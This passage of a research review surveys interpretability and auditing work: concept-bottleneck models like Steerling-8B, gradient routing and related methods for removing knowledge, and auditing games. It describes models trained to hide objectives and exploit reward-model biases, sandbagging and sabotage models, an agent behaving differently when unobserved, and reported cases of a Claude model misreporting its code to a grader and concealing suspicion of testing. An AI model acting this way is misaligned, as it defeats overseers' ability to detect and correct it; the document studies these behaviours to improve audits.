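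Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe inherent interpretability as a "targeted guarantee" for specified questions, not an account of every neuron or attention head. They partly address this gap with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word of the prompt matters. It gradually changes a word's vector from that of a mask to its real value and adds up the effect on the output. Ismail and colleagues apply the same method to a concept's activation, so an auditor can link words in the prompt to concepts and concepts to the output.

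This could reveal that the postcode mattered in the loan example. The mask is a better starting point than an arbitrary vector because the model learned during training that a mask means missing information. However, training included only masks and real words, never blends of the two, so the method still relies partly on unfamiliar inputs. The method also identifies influential words without explaining the steps that connect them to the concept.

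Guide Labs also offers to trace outputs to training data, but this is even weaker evidence. The system retrieves chunks of training text that resemble the output, and Madsen and colleagues state that resemblance does not show influence. The company's earlier post on harmful outputs was less careful and described the retrieved documents as the sources that shaped those outputs.

### Concept leakage

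A concept can carry more information than its label suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Suppose its activation is 0.7 in passages about men's sport and 0.9 in passages about women's. An auditor would read both as "sports is present", while the output layer could use the difference to help choose a pronoun. The concept's contribution to each logit would still be exact, but the label would only partly describe what the concept encodes.

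Ordinary training encourages leakage because any extra information that improves predictions lowers the loss. To reduce this, Guide Labs often replaces the model's predicted activations with the labels during training. Each label is either 0 or 1, so it cannot carry information beyond whether the concept is present. In a test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing the activations half the time gave a score of about 3.7 out of 5 for how well the tokens each concept promoted matched its name. When Guide Labs phased out the replacement early in training, the score stalled at about 2.6. Because no labels are available when people use the model, Guide Labs had to phase out the replacement completely in Steerling-8B's second run, but the score held at 3.77.

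This is good evidence that the replacement keeps concepts close to their labels, and that the benefit lasts after the replacement stops. But the score depends only on a concept's direction, not its activations, so the sports concept could leak gender without changing the score. The penalty on correlation wouldn't detect this either, since it compares known concepts with discovered ones. The penalty also rose from 1.55 to 2.86 after instruction tuning, so the two groups overlapped more in the version people are most likely to use. A direct test would be to try predicting gender from the sports activation in passages that all have the sports label. None of Guide Labs' four main measures does this.

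### Training a model to look readable

A more basic objection is that training rewards the model for having readable concepts, whether or not it uses them to reach its answers. A sceptical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. The post argues that the model could appear interpretable even if the listed concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

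Taken literally, this claim is wrong about the last layer, where changing a concept while holding the remainder fixed changes the logits. But the model may have computed its answer before that layer. It could compute "Paris" halfway through the network and activate a French geography concept at the end because training rewards it for labelling the text correctly. Deleting the concept would then make "Paris" less likely, even though the model didn't use the concept to compute that answer.

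Guide Labs can reply that the concepts account for most of each prediction and that steering them changes what the model writes. The first point concerns only the last layer. The steering results are more relevant because the edit begins earlier, but they are not clear evidence either. Before the special training, a third of concepts did not respond to steering at all. That training rewarded the model for activating each injected concept and producing words associated with it. A model that passes the steering test afterward has learned to respond to the edit. This is useful for control, but it does not show that the concept normally has the same role.

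The labels may also impose categories that do not suit the model. The discovered concepts are meant to address this, since the model can use them for whatever the list leaves out. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, the word for "you" in six languages, and broken text encoding, which are plausible categories that the company had not supplied. Most discovered concepts scored about 0.20–0.30 on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's own vectors, compared with 0.35–0.45 for known ones. Auditors will therefore probably find the discovered concepts somewhat harder to interpret.

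Madsen and colleagues argue that labels added after training have a worse problem, because equally good models can work differently inside and a new training run may need a new explanation. A fixed list conveniently lets an auditor look for the same concepts in every version of a model, but two versions may use the same concept differently. The list also consists mostly of topics, and labeling a text's topic does not show whether the model is following a rule or hiding something, which an auditor is more likely to want to know.

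### More than one checkpoint

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that a single layer of concepts is not enough for an audit, however good its labels are, because it captures only one moment in a computation with many steps. Yang proposes a standard called generative interpretability, which requires a model to pass through several checkpoints as it computes an output. People should be able to read the meaning of each checkpoint directly and change its values, and the rest of the computation should depend on those values.

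Yang's example is a model handling a customer's refund request, with a checkpoint at the refund amount because a mistake there could be expensive. Suppose the customer paid $80 and the checkpoint shows $800. A person could correct the amount before the model acts on it. To find the cause, they would also need to see earlier values, such as the price the model read from the order and the refund rule it applied. If both are correct, the error is in the calculation.

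Yang supports the need for several checkpoints with a theoretical result and a study of clinical errors that included Steerling-8B, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). The theoretical result is that any efficiently computable function can be broken down into a network of simple steps. This is weak support, because a trained network may not compute the function through those steps. The refund example is stronger support. A payment system outside the model could also block an $800 refund, but it couldn't show which step went wrong.

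Yang proposes combining neural networks with symbolic systems, which work with explicit facts and rules. Parts of the model would stay unreadable, because making all of it readable would sacrifice most of the capacity that networks gain from superposition. In NLProlog, an existing system, the steps of a logical proof are readable, while a neural network judges within each step whether two phrases mean nearly the same thing. A symbolic value such as "$80" leaves less room for leakage than an activation that can take any value between 0 and 1. But the checkpoints would protect an auditor only if the model had no other route for the same information, and Yang reports no experiments that test this.

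Nobody has yet built a symbolic vocabulary broad enough for a general language model. Experts can write one for a narrow field, but Yang points to Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to encode general knowledge by hand and never reached that breadth. Yang is now studying whether software can align and merge the many existing specialised vocabularies. Guide Labs' automatic labelling shows that a list of tens of thousands of topics is feasible. A refund checkpoint also needs vocabulary for amounts, rules and the relations between them.

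## Confining a subject's knowledge to removable parameters

Guide Labs used labels on its training text to tie a model's activations to named topics. Developers can also use such labels to control which weights each passage updates during training. If biology articles update only a small, known group of weights, setting those weights to zero after training should leave the model with little knowledge of biology. Because the developer usually chooses these weights before training, an auditor knows which ones to remove, but not what they compute. VPD instead searches for separate parts in existing weights.

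### Choosing which weights may learn

For each training example, the gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example's label. Normally, the gradient at a point v in the network is a sum over the later points u that use v's output. Gradient routing adds a factor α to each term:

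G(v) = Σ α(v→u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, the example cannot change any weights through that connection. The masks affect only the gradient, so the whole network still helps to predict every example.

The researchers first tried to remove one subject, stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added neurons to the model, directed the updates from selected words in those stories to the new neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. When only some of the woodland stories were labelled, this removed the subject more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of training (data filtering). However, the model became worse at the other stories.

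A test on a 0.7-billion-parameter model had similar drawbacks. The researchers directed updates from 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biosecurity text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially harmed general performance more than the targeted knowledge. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned the model on web text and retrained it on two biosecurity passages. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biosecurity text, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

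### Three kinds of training text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In every layer, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons for the subject they plan to remove. The layers have 2,048 MLP neurons in one experiment and 4,096 in the other, so the reserved share is about 3% or less. SGTM treats each passage according to its label:

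| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as being about the subject | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as text to retain | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

If a biology passage gives a gradient of 0.4 for a reserved weight and 0.9 for another weight, SGTM keeps the 0.4 and replaces the 0.9 with zero, so only the reserved weight changes. On text to retain, the model predicts without the reserved weights, so the rest of the network learns not to depend on them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

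The original gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations. This also altered the gradients that reached earlier parts of the network and let some updates from training on the subject into weights that would stay in the model. SGTM calculates every gradient normally, then discards the unwanted ones. When Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods on Wikipedia text, gradient routing's final losses were similar to those a model trained on filtered data had reached after only 20% of its training.

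### Why unlabelled text updates the reserved weights

The unlabelled group matters because nobody can label a huge training set perfectly. Both research groups rely on absorption, the tendency of unlabelled text about the subject to update the reserved weights too. Cloud and colleagues saw this when they directed updates from a single token, "California", to one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", none of which the researchers had routed.

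They suggest that absorption happens in three steps. First, labelled examples create useful features in the reserved weights. These features then help predict related unlabelled text, which lowers the model's error. The lower error shrinks the gradient, so training pushes the other weights less strongly towards learning the same features. For example, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the reserved weights have already raised p from 0.2 to 0.9, the gradient shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1.

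Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They turned the masks off and measured the size of each update relative to the weights. Spanish text mainly updated the reserved weights, and did so much more strongly than English. This supports absorption, but the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size does not explain why they learned so little Spanish. The researchers suggest that the direction of an update matters as well.

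### Removing Spanish

Shilov and colleagues trained the bilingual model, which had 64 million parameters, on 1.2 billion tokens of simple stories. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses part of a subject. Even a few unlabelled Spanish stories quickly made data filtering less effective, while SGTM's effectiveness declined more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM left the model almost as bad at Spanish as perfect filtering did. Its English was about as good as the imperfectly filtered model's was after 80% of training.

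To measure how much Spanish reached the weights that stay in the model, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. They then asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to match the SGTM model's loss after removal:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens.

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. It predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of the second count to the first, which is about 0.007 here. Under this definition, filtering always has a leakage of 1.

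Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. This is encouraging, but all these models are tiny. The measure also depends only on how well the model predicts Spanish after the deletion, so it would not detect Spanish knowledge that remained in the other weights but needed the deleted ones to work.

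### Removing biology

The second experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. An article classified as medicine or chemistry could still contain biology, so the labels had realistic errors. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

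They converted each final loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 99% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1% of its training compute. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Test text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

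Elsewhere, the researchers report a 6% penalty to general knowledge. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one because they trained for the same number of steps and spent more of them on general subjects. The penalty for choosing SGTM over filtering is therefore larger than 6%.

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, and at any given loss on retained text, its model was worse at biology than models trained with either filter. But a developer who wants to keep medicine and chemistry might reasonably prefer the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology with far less damage to those subjects. Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering could be practical in this setting, but argue that it would be riskier for frontier models, which might learn a lot from the few passages a filter misses.

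The removal was hard to reverse. The researchers fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model did. This took 92 million biology tokens for both the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model, about two thirds of the roughly 137 million in the original training data, and 85 million for the weakly filtered model. It took only 13 million for a model treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a standard method that disrupts a trained model's activations on the unwanted subject. At first, however, the SGTM model relearned faster than a weakly filtered model with the same general ability, so some of its biology was probably easy to recover.

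The SGTM model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before the deletion, so most of its weakness came from the restrictions during training, which kept it from learning the subject well. In a looser version, the researchers reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text update the embeddings and the MLP layers' output weights. This model had a biology penalty of 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. An auditor should ask for the penalty both before and after deletion, since a poor score after removal does not show that the removed part held the knowledge.

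### Parts that come to depend on each other

Strict separation can harm a model's general ability. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. Within the MLP layers, the repeated stories could update only a set of memory neurons, and the other stories only the remaining neurons. The model was considerably worse at new stories than an ordinary model, even with all its neurons in place. Deleting the memory neurons made it worse still, and the damage grew as training went on.

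The researchers attribute this to co-adaptation, in which parts of a network learn to rely on each other although they train on different data. Suppose the right value for some quantity is 10, and the memory neurons happen to add 3 on ordinary text. The other neurons then learn to supply 7. Deleting the memory neurons to remove the knowledge stored in them therefore also damages the rest of the network, because it leaves the value at 7. If the other neurons had trained alone, they would have learned to supply 10.

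This result applies less directly to SGTM, which trains partly with the reserved weights switched off and lets unlabelled text update all the weights. Repeated stories are also harder to separate from similar stories than Spanish is from English. Still, the 5–6% penalty on general knowledge and the much larger damage to knowledge of medicine and chemistry suggest that SGTM does not completely avoid the problem.

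In a gentler method proposed by Ghosal and colleagues, all text updates a shared group of neurons, and each repeated passage also switches on its own selection from a pool of "sink" neurons. Training on other passages overwrites what the shared neurons memorise about any one passage but changes its sinks less often, so memorised details build up in the sinks while the shared neurons learn what many passages have in common. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorised and new text without harming performance on new text. Shilov and colleagues tested a version of SGTM that closely resembles this method. It kept more general knowledge than standard SGTM but gave a worse trade-off between keeping general knowledge and removing knowledge of biology.

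The same team later applied sinks to whole sources in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). They gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles 100 sinks per layer from a pool of 8,000. Switching to the sinks of the most similar article removed most facts that appeared only in the original article, while facts shared by several articles survived. The results closely matched retraining without the article. Each sink serves about 75,000 articles on average, so an auditor could not attribute any single neuron to one article.

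*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends SGTM to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM. GRAM adds a small module for each subject to every MLP layer. Text about a subject always updates that subject's module, but updates the rest of the network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). GRAM also switches on a random module during some of the general training, so that general ability does not depend on which modules are present.

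In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting modules gave results close to those of data filtering. The researchers also removed half the labels from an 800-million-parameter model's training data. After module deletion, this model predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model at 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. This result is consistent with absorption, though Roland and colleagues say that explanation needs direct investigation. They removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss the same kind of passage. They also acknowledge that larger models remained better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied GRAM to its Claude models or tested it at frontier scale.

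### Moving knowledge in a trained model

These methods all require training a model from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move knowledge that a finished model already has. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP layer into many small networks called experts. A part called the router chooses a few experts for each token. REX has four steps:

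1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router favours most for the unwanted subject compared with general text. Add a copy of each and weaken the originals.
2. Train the model further, so that text about the subject updates only the new experts and general text updates only the original ones. Extra loss terms teach the router to send the subject to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts.
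4. Use RMU to clean up what remains.

The researchers tested REX on three models. These are percentages on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing would score 25%:

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
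| Cleaned model after further fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts, which were then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deleting the new experts left Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 with about two thirds of their original advantage over guessing, and Gemma 4 with more than four fifths. Cleanup then removed most of the remaining advantage. Qwen3.5's general knowledge score fell from 82.4% to 77.2% over the whole process, with much of the loss in biology and health.

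The new experts held relevant knowledge. When Jin and colleagues put them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the score by 15.1 points, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it by only 0.5. But before cleanup, Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9% without the new experts, so REX had apparently copied much of the knowledge into them instead of moving it. An auditor who tested only whether the new experts mattered would have missed the knowledge that remained elsewhere in the model.

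Further fine-tuning shows how much of the knowledge the cleanup suppressed rather than removed. The researchers trained the cleaned models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their scores from before the cleanup. REX did much better when the researchers fine-tuned the model with the new experts in place and then deleted them, because the experts absorbed many of the updates related to the subject. That would help a developer who does all the fine-tuning before release. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the scores from fine-tuning the cleaned models are more relevant to the risk after release. Those scores were still well below the 71.5–81.0% that the three models reached after RMU alone and the same fine-tuning.

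### What a removable part tells an auditor

Cloud and colleagues argue that safety does not require a full understanding of a network if developers can control the few mechanisms that matter. An auditor can test a reserved part directly by running the same prompt with and without it and comparing the outputs. Cloud and colleagues also suggest monitoring the part for strong activity as a sign that the model is using the capability.

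Neither test shows what the part computes. If a model gives a wrong answer about a disease, an auditor could find that the answer depends on the biology weights but couldn't tell whether the model recalled a false fact or reasoned badly from a true one. The part may not be interpretable on its own, because it was trained while the rest of the network was active and may only adjust what other weights supply. Removing it also doesn't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt, a weakness that Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share with filtering.

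The developer must also know in advance what to isolate and be able to label some examples of it. This is easier for a school subject than for a hidden motive, but Cloud and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour. They trained an agent on a small grid where it should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. In some episodes, the training process could not detect which one the agent had reached, and the agent could tell when it was being observed. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when observed and to go to nearby ghosts when unobserved.

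With gradient routing, the labelled episodes trained separate modules for the two behaviours, and the researchers then used only the diamond module. The agent did better than the ordinary agent even when the training process could observe only 1% of squares. This is closer to what an auditor would want from a language model, but the grid had just 25 squares and the researchers already knew both behaviours. The method also works only if the agent still acts coherently after losing a module, which the researchers do not expect to hold in general.

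## Whether internal access helps auditors find and fix faults

In the grid experiment, Cloud and colleagues already knew which behaviour they wanted to remove, but an auditor usually has to find out what is wrong with a model first. An internal tool may fail to help because it isolates the wrong thing, or because it isolates the right thing in a form the auditor can't use. The behaviour may also be too spread out in the model for a small edit to change it. Few studies can distinguish between these causes.

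### A game with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game in which four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku without knowing what objective the researchers had trained into it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the two stages of that training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first learned from text that included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The biases ranged from a harmless preference for recipes with chocolate to a dangerous aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor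 had to connect many small oddities in the model's behavior to a single motive, which was to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success at this task had relied crucially on access to the training data, so the teams' success is weak evidence that reading activations helps. Once a team knows the answer, it also can't repeat the task with different tools.

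Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, avoided this problem by giving the game to AI agents, which can restart as often as researchers like. An agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. The researchers developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on others.

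The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been a complicated way of searching the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with tools trained only on generic text. Their new tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two modified copies of the model being audited. One turns an activation vector h into a short written explanation, and the other turns the explanation back into a vector ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so an explanation scores well if it preserves the information in the vector. The explanations account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. They also contain many false statements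 about the prompt, and the researchers recommend trusting only themes that recur over several tokens.

Agents with this tool could find the hidden objective without any training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the explanations, which described the behaviour as a known reward model bias. An ordinary sparse autoencoder at the same layer did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward model bias.

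The first tool may have isolated the wrong thing, since another tool found the idea at the same layer. But the researchers built the second tool from the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford documents, and it may have supplied part of the idea instead of reading it from the activations. It also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. It gave no benefit to agents that could search only the pretraining text, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. It helped agents that could also search the data from later training, and they mostly looked there instead.

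### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing a tool on one model gives limited evidence of how well it works. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess to the behaviour, using either a standard method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

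An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. Some of the added tools worked from outside the model. Prefilling forces the model to start its answer with chosen words, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text. In the assisted versions, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

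| What the agent had besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Internal edits meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The five internal tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the standard training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The attempt to make models more honest did the most harm, because the edited models often reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

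The outside tools did not help either until a second model wrote the prompts. That assistance accounts for most of their advantage, so the results don't simply show that questioning a model works better than looking inside it. Three of the internal tools also read activations from only 50 generic prompts, a serious handicap when a behaviour appears only in a particular context. For example, one model gave nothing but positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool exposed this. With assisted user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

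Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. This helps show whether an audit failed because the tool isolated the wrong thing or because the auditor couldn't use it. Several tools did well in this test but did not help the agent. In one example, the audited model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating. Agents also often ignored useful tools, and never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

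A more capable agent might make better use of the same clues, so the low scores for internal tools may not last. However, planting a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually readable traces, which would make these models easier to audit from the inside than a model that developed a fault on its own.

### Readings that auditors could not trust

Human auditors can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or hiding how capable they were. A red team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, and three were benign but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had correctly identified one sandbagger, missed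 the other and wrongly accused all three benign models.

The auditors had trained probes to detect deception from activations, and these correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests. But the distracting habits also set off the probes, and the auditors had no good way to tell correct readings from false alarms. Taylor and colleagues could establish that the probes had partly isolated the wrong thing only because they knew the answers afterwards. They also tried sparse autoencoders after the game, when nobody was blind any longer, so those results are poor evidence that the auditors could have won with them.

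In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved benign models too, so the auditors still got only two of five right. A developer who only wants to remove sandbagging could use this training without knowing which models were sandbagging or what inside them caused it.

Auditors can succeed without internal tools when a model does not hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one researcher had two hours to find three saboteurs among five models, using about 2,100 automated test conversations per model. The researcher classified all five correctly. The automated auditor's own report identified only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid clear evidence in individual ones.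 These saboteurs sometimes stated their intentions openly, so the result is weak evidence about models that conceal them.

### Audits before release

Anthropic has also used internal tools to audit models before releasing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, written explanations of the model's activations showed that it had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

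In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that the model drew more strongly on its earlier answer than on the tool's result. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model's instructions forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The explanations showed the model considering how to mislead a grader.

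The explanations also suggested that Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested without saying so. Signs of this suspicion appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced it. Nobody can directly check what the model believed, but the rate generally fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, as expected if the measure is sound.

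The language fault is the most useful example for an auditor because reading the activations led to a probable cause that a developer can remove from the data. But these examples are selected successes without a comparison group, so they do not show how long auditors would have needed to find the same causes by other methods, or how often the tool misled them.

### Correcting missed emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues tested repair directly in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave two models 400 short medical cases, including 144 that doctors had judged hazardous, and asked which patients needed urgent attention. Steerling-8B identified 51 of the hazards and Qwen 2.5 7B identified 65. A linear probe on Qwen's activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random benign one 98.2% of the time. The researchers concluded that Qwen's activations distinguished hazardous from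 benign cases almost perfectly, but its answers often didn't reflect this.

They then tried to correct the missed hazards by editing activations. In Steerling-8B, they changed the concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they either set sparse autoencoder features to the levels typical of recognised hazards or added a direction that pointed from the average missed hazard towards the average recognised one. These are the results for the most favourable settings:

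| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, added direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, added direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling-8B edits were no better than random ones. The best fixed setting switched the hazard concepts off, which is odd because the aim was to make the model notice hazards. The corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Only the last edit in the table and a nearly identical one a layer earlier had a clearly useful balance, and the last edit still left 60 of the 79 errors. The researchers had computed its direction from the same cases they tested it on, so it might do worse on new patients.

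Several weaknesses make the gap between knowledge and action look larger than it is. The software that judged the answers searched for keywords, so it missed many correct answers, such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A better version raised Qwen's share of recognised hazards from 45% (65 hazards) to 73% (about 105). So roughly half of the errors that the edits were supposed to correct may not have been errors. Basu and colleagues argue that this affects edited and unedited answers equally. But an edit could still earn credit for changing the wording of an answer that was already right.

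Some of the probe's success may also have come from differences in style between real and invented cases. One doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages from patient encounters. A probe that detected only whether a case was real or invented would score about 83%. The actual score is well above this, so the probe probably did detect hazards.

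No human had to interpret anything in this experiment, so an auditor's misunderstanding cannot explain the failure. The experiment does not distinguish between the other two explanations. Basu and colleagues suggest that the behaviour depends on many parts of the network and that later layers compensate for an edit. But Qwen may never use the information that the probe detected, in which case the researchers edited the wrong thing. The autoencoder result is even harder to interpret, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on only 400 cases and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, far more than in a typical sparse dictionary. The autoencoder edit changed no answers, so it may also not have been applied to the model. Testing a very large edit could have ruled this out.

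### Sparse features against simple probes

The clinical study used its probe to show what the model represented, but a probe can also be a practical monitor. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well simple probes and sparse autoencoders detected harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. To make the task harder, they tested on different datasets and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) from those used in training. Some test requests looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous prompt.

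A linear probe on the full activation vector was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them well but did clearly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

To help explain the failure, the researchers trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation vector instead of the original vector. This probe also did worse on new requests, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information. The test didn't involve an auditor interpreting features or any edits to the network, which leaves the autoencoder itself as the problem. It remains unclear whether the autoencoder missed the model's concept of harmful intent or the model has no single concept of it,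 in which case the probe may combine many weaker signals.

The autoencoders did reveal accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well.

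Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on autoencoders lower priority in response, though they still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. Later evidence mostly supports their decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

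Probes cannot replace dictionaries for every use. Someone has to name the property and collect labelled examples before training a probe, while a dictionary might suggest a property nobody had thought of. The sandbagging game also shows that a probe can respond to habits its designers did not expect.

### Parts that move during training
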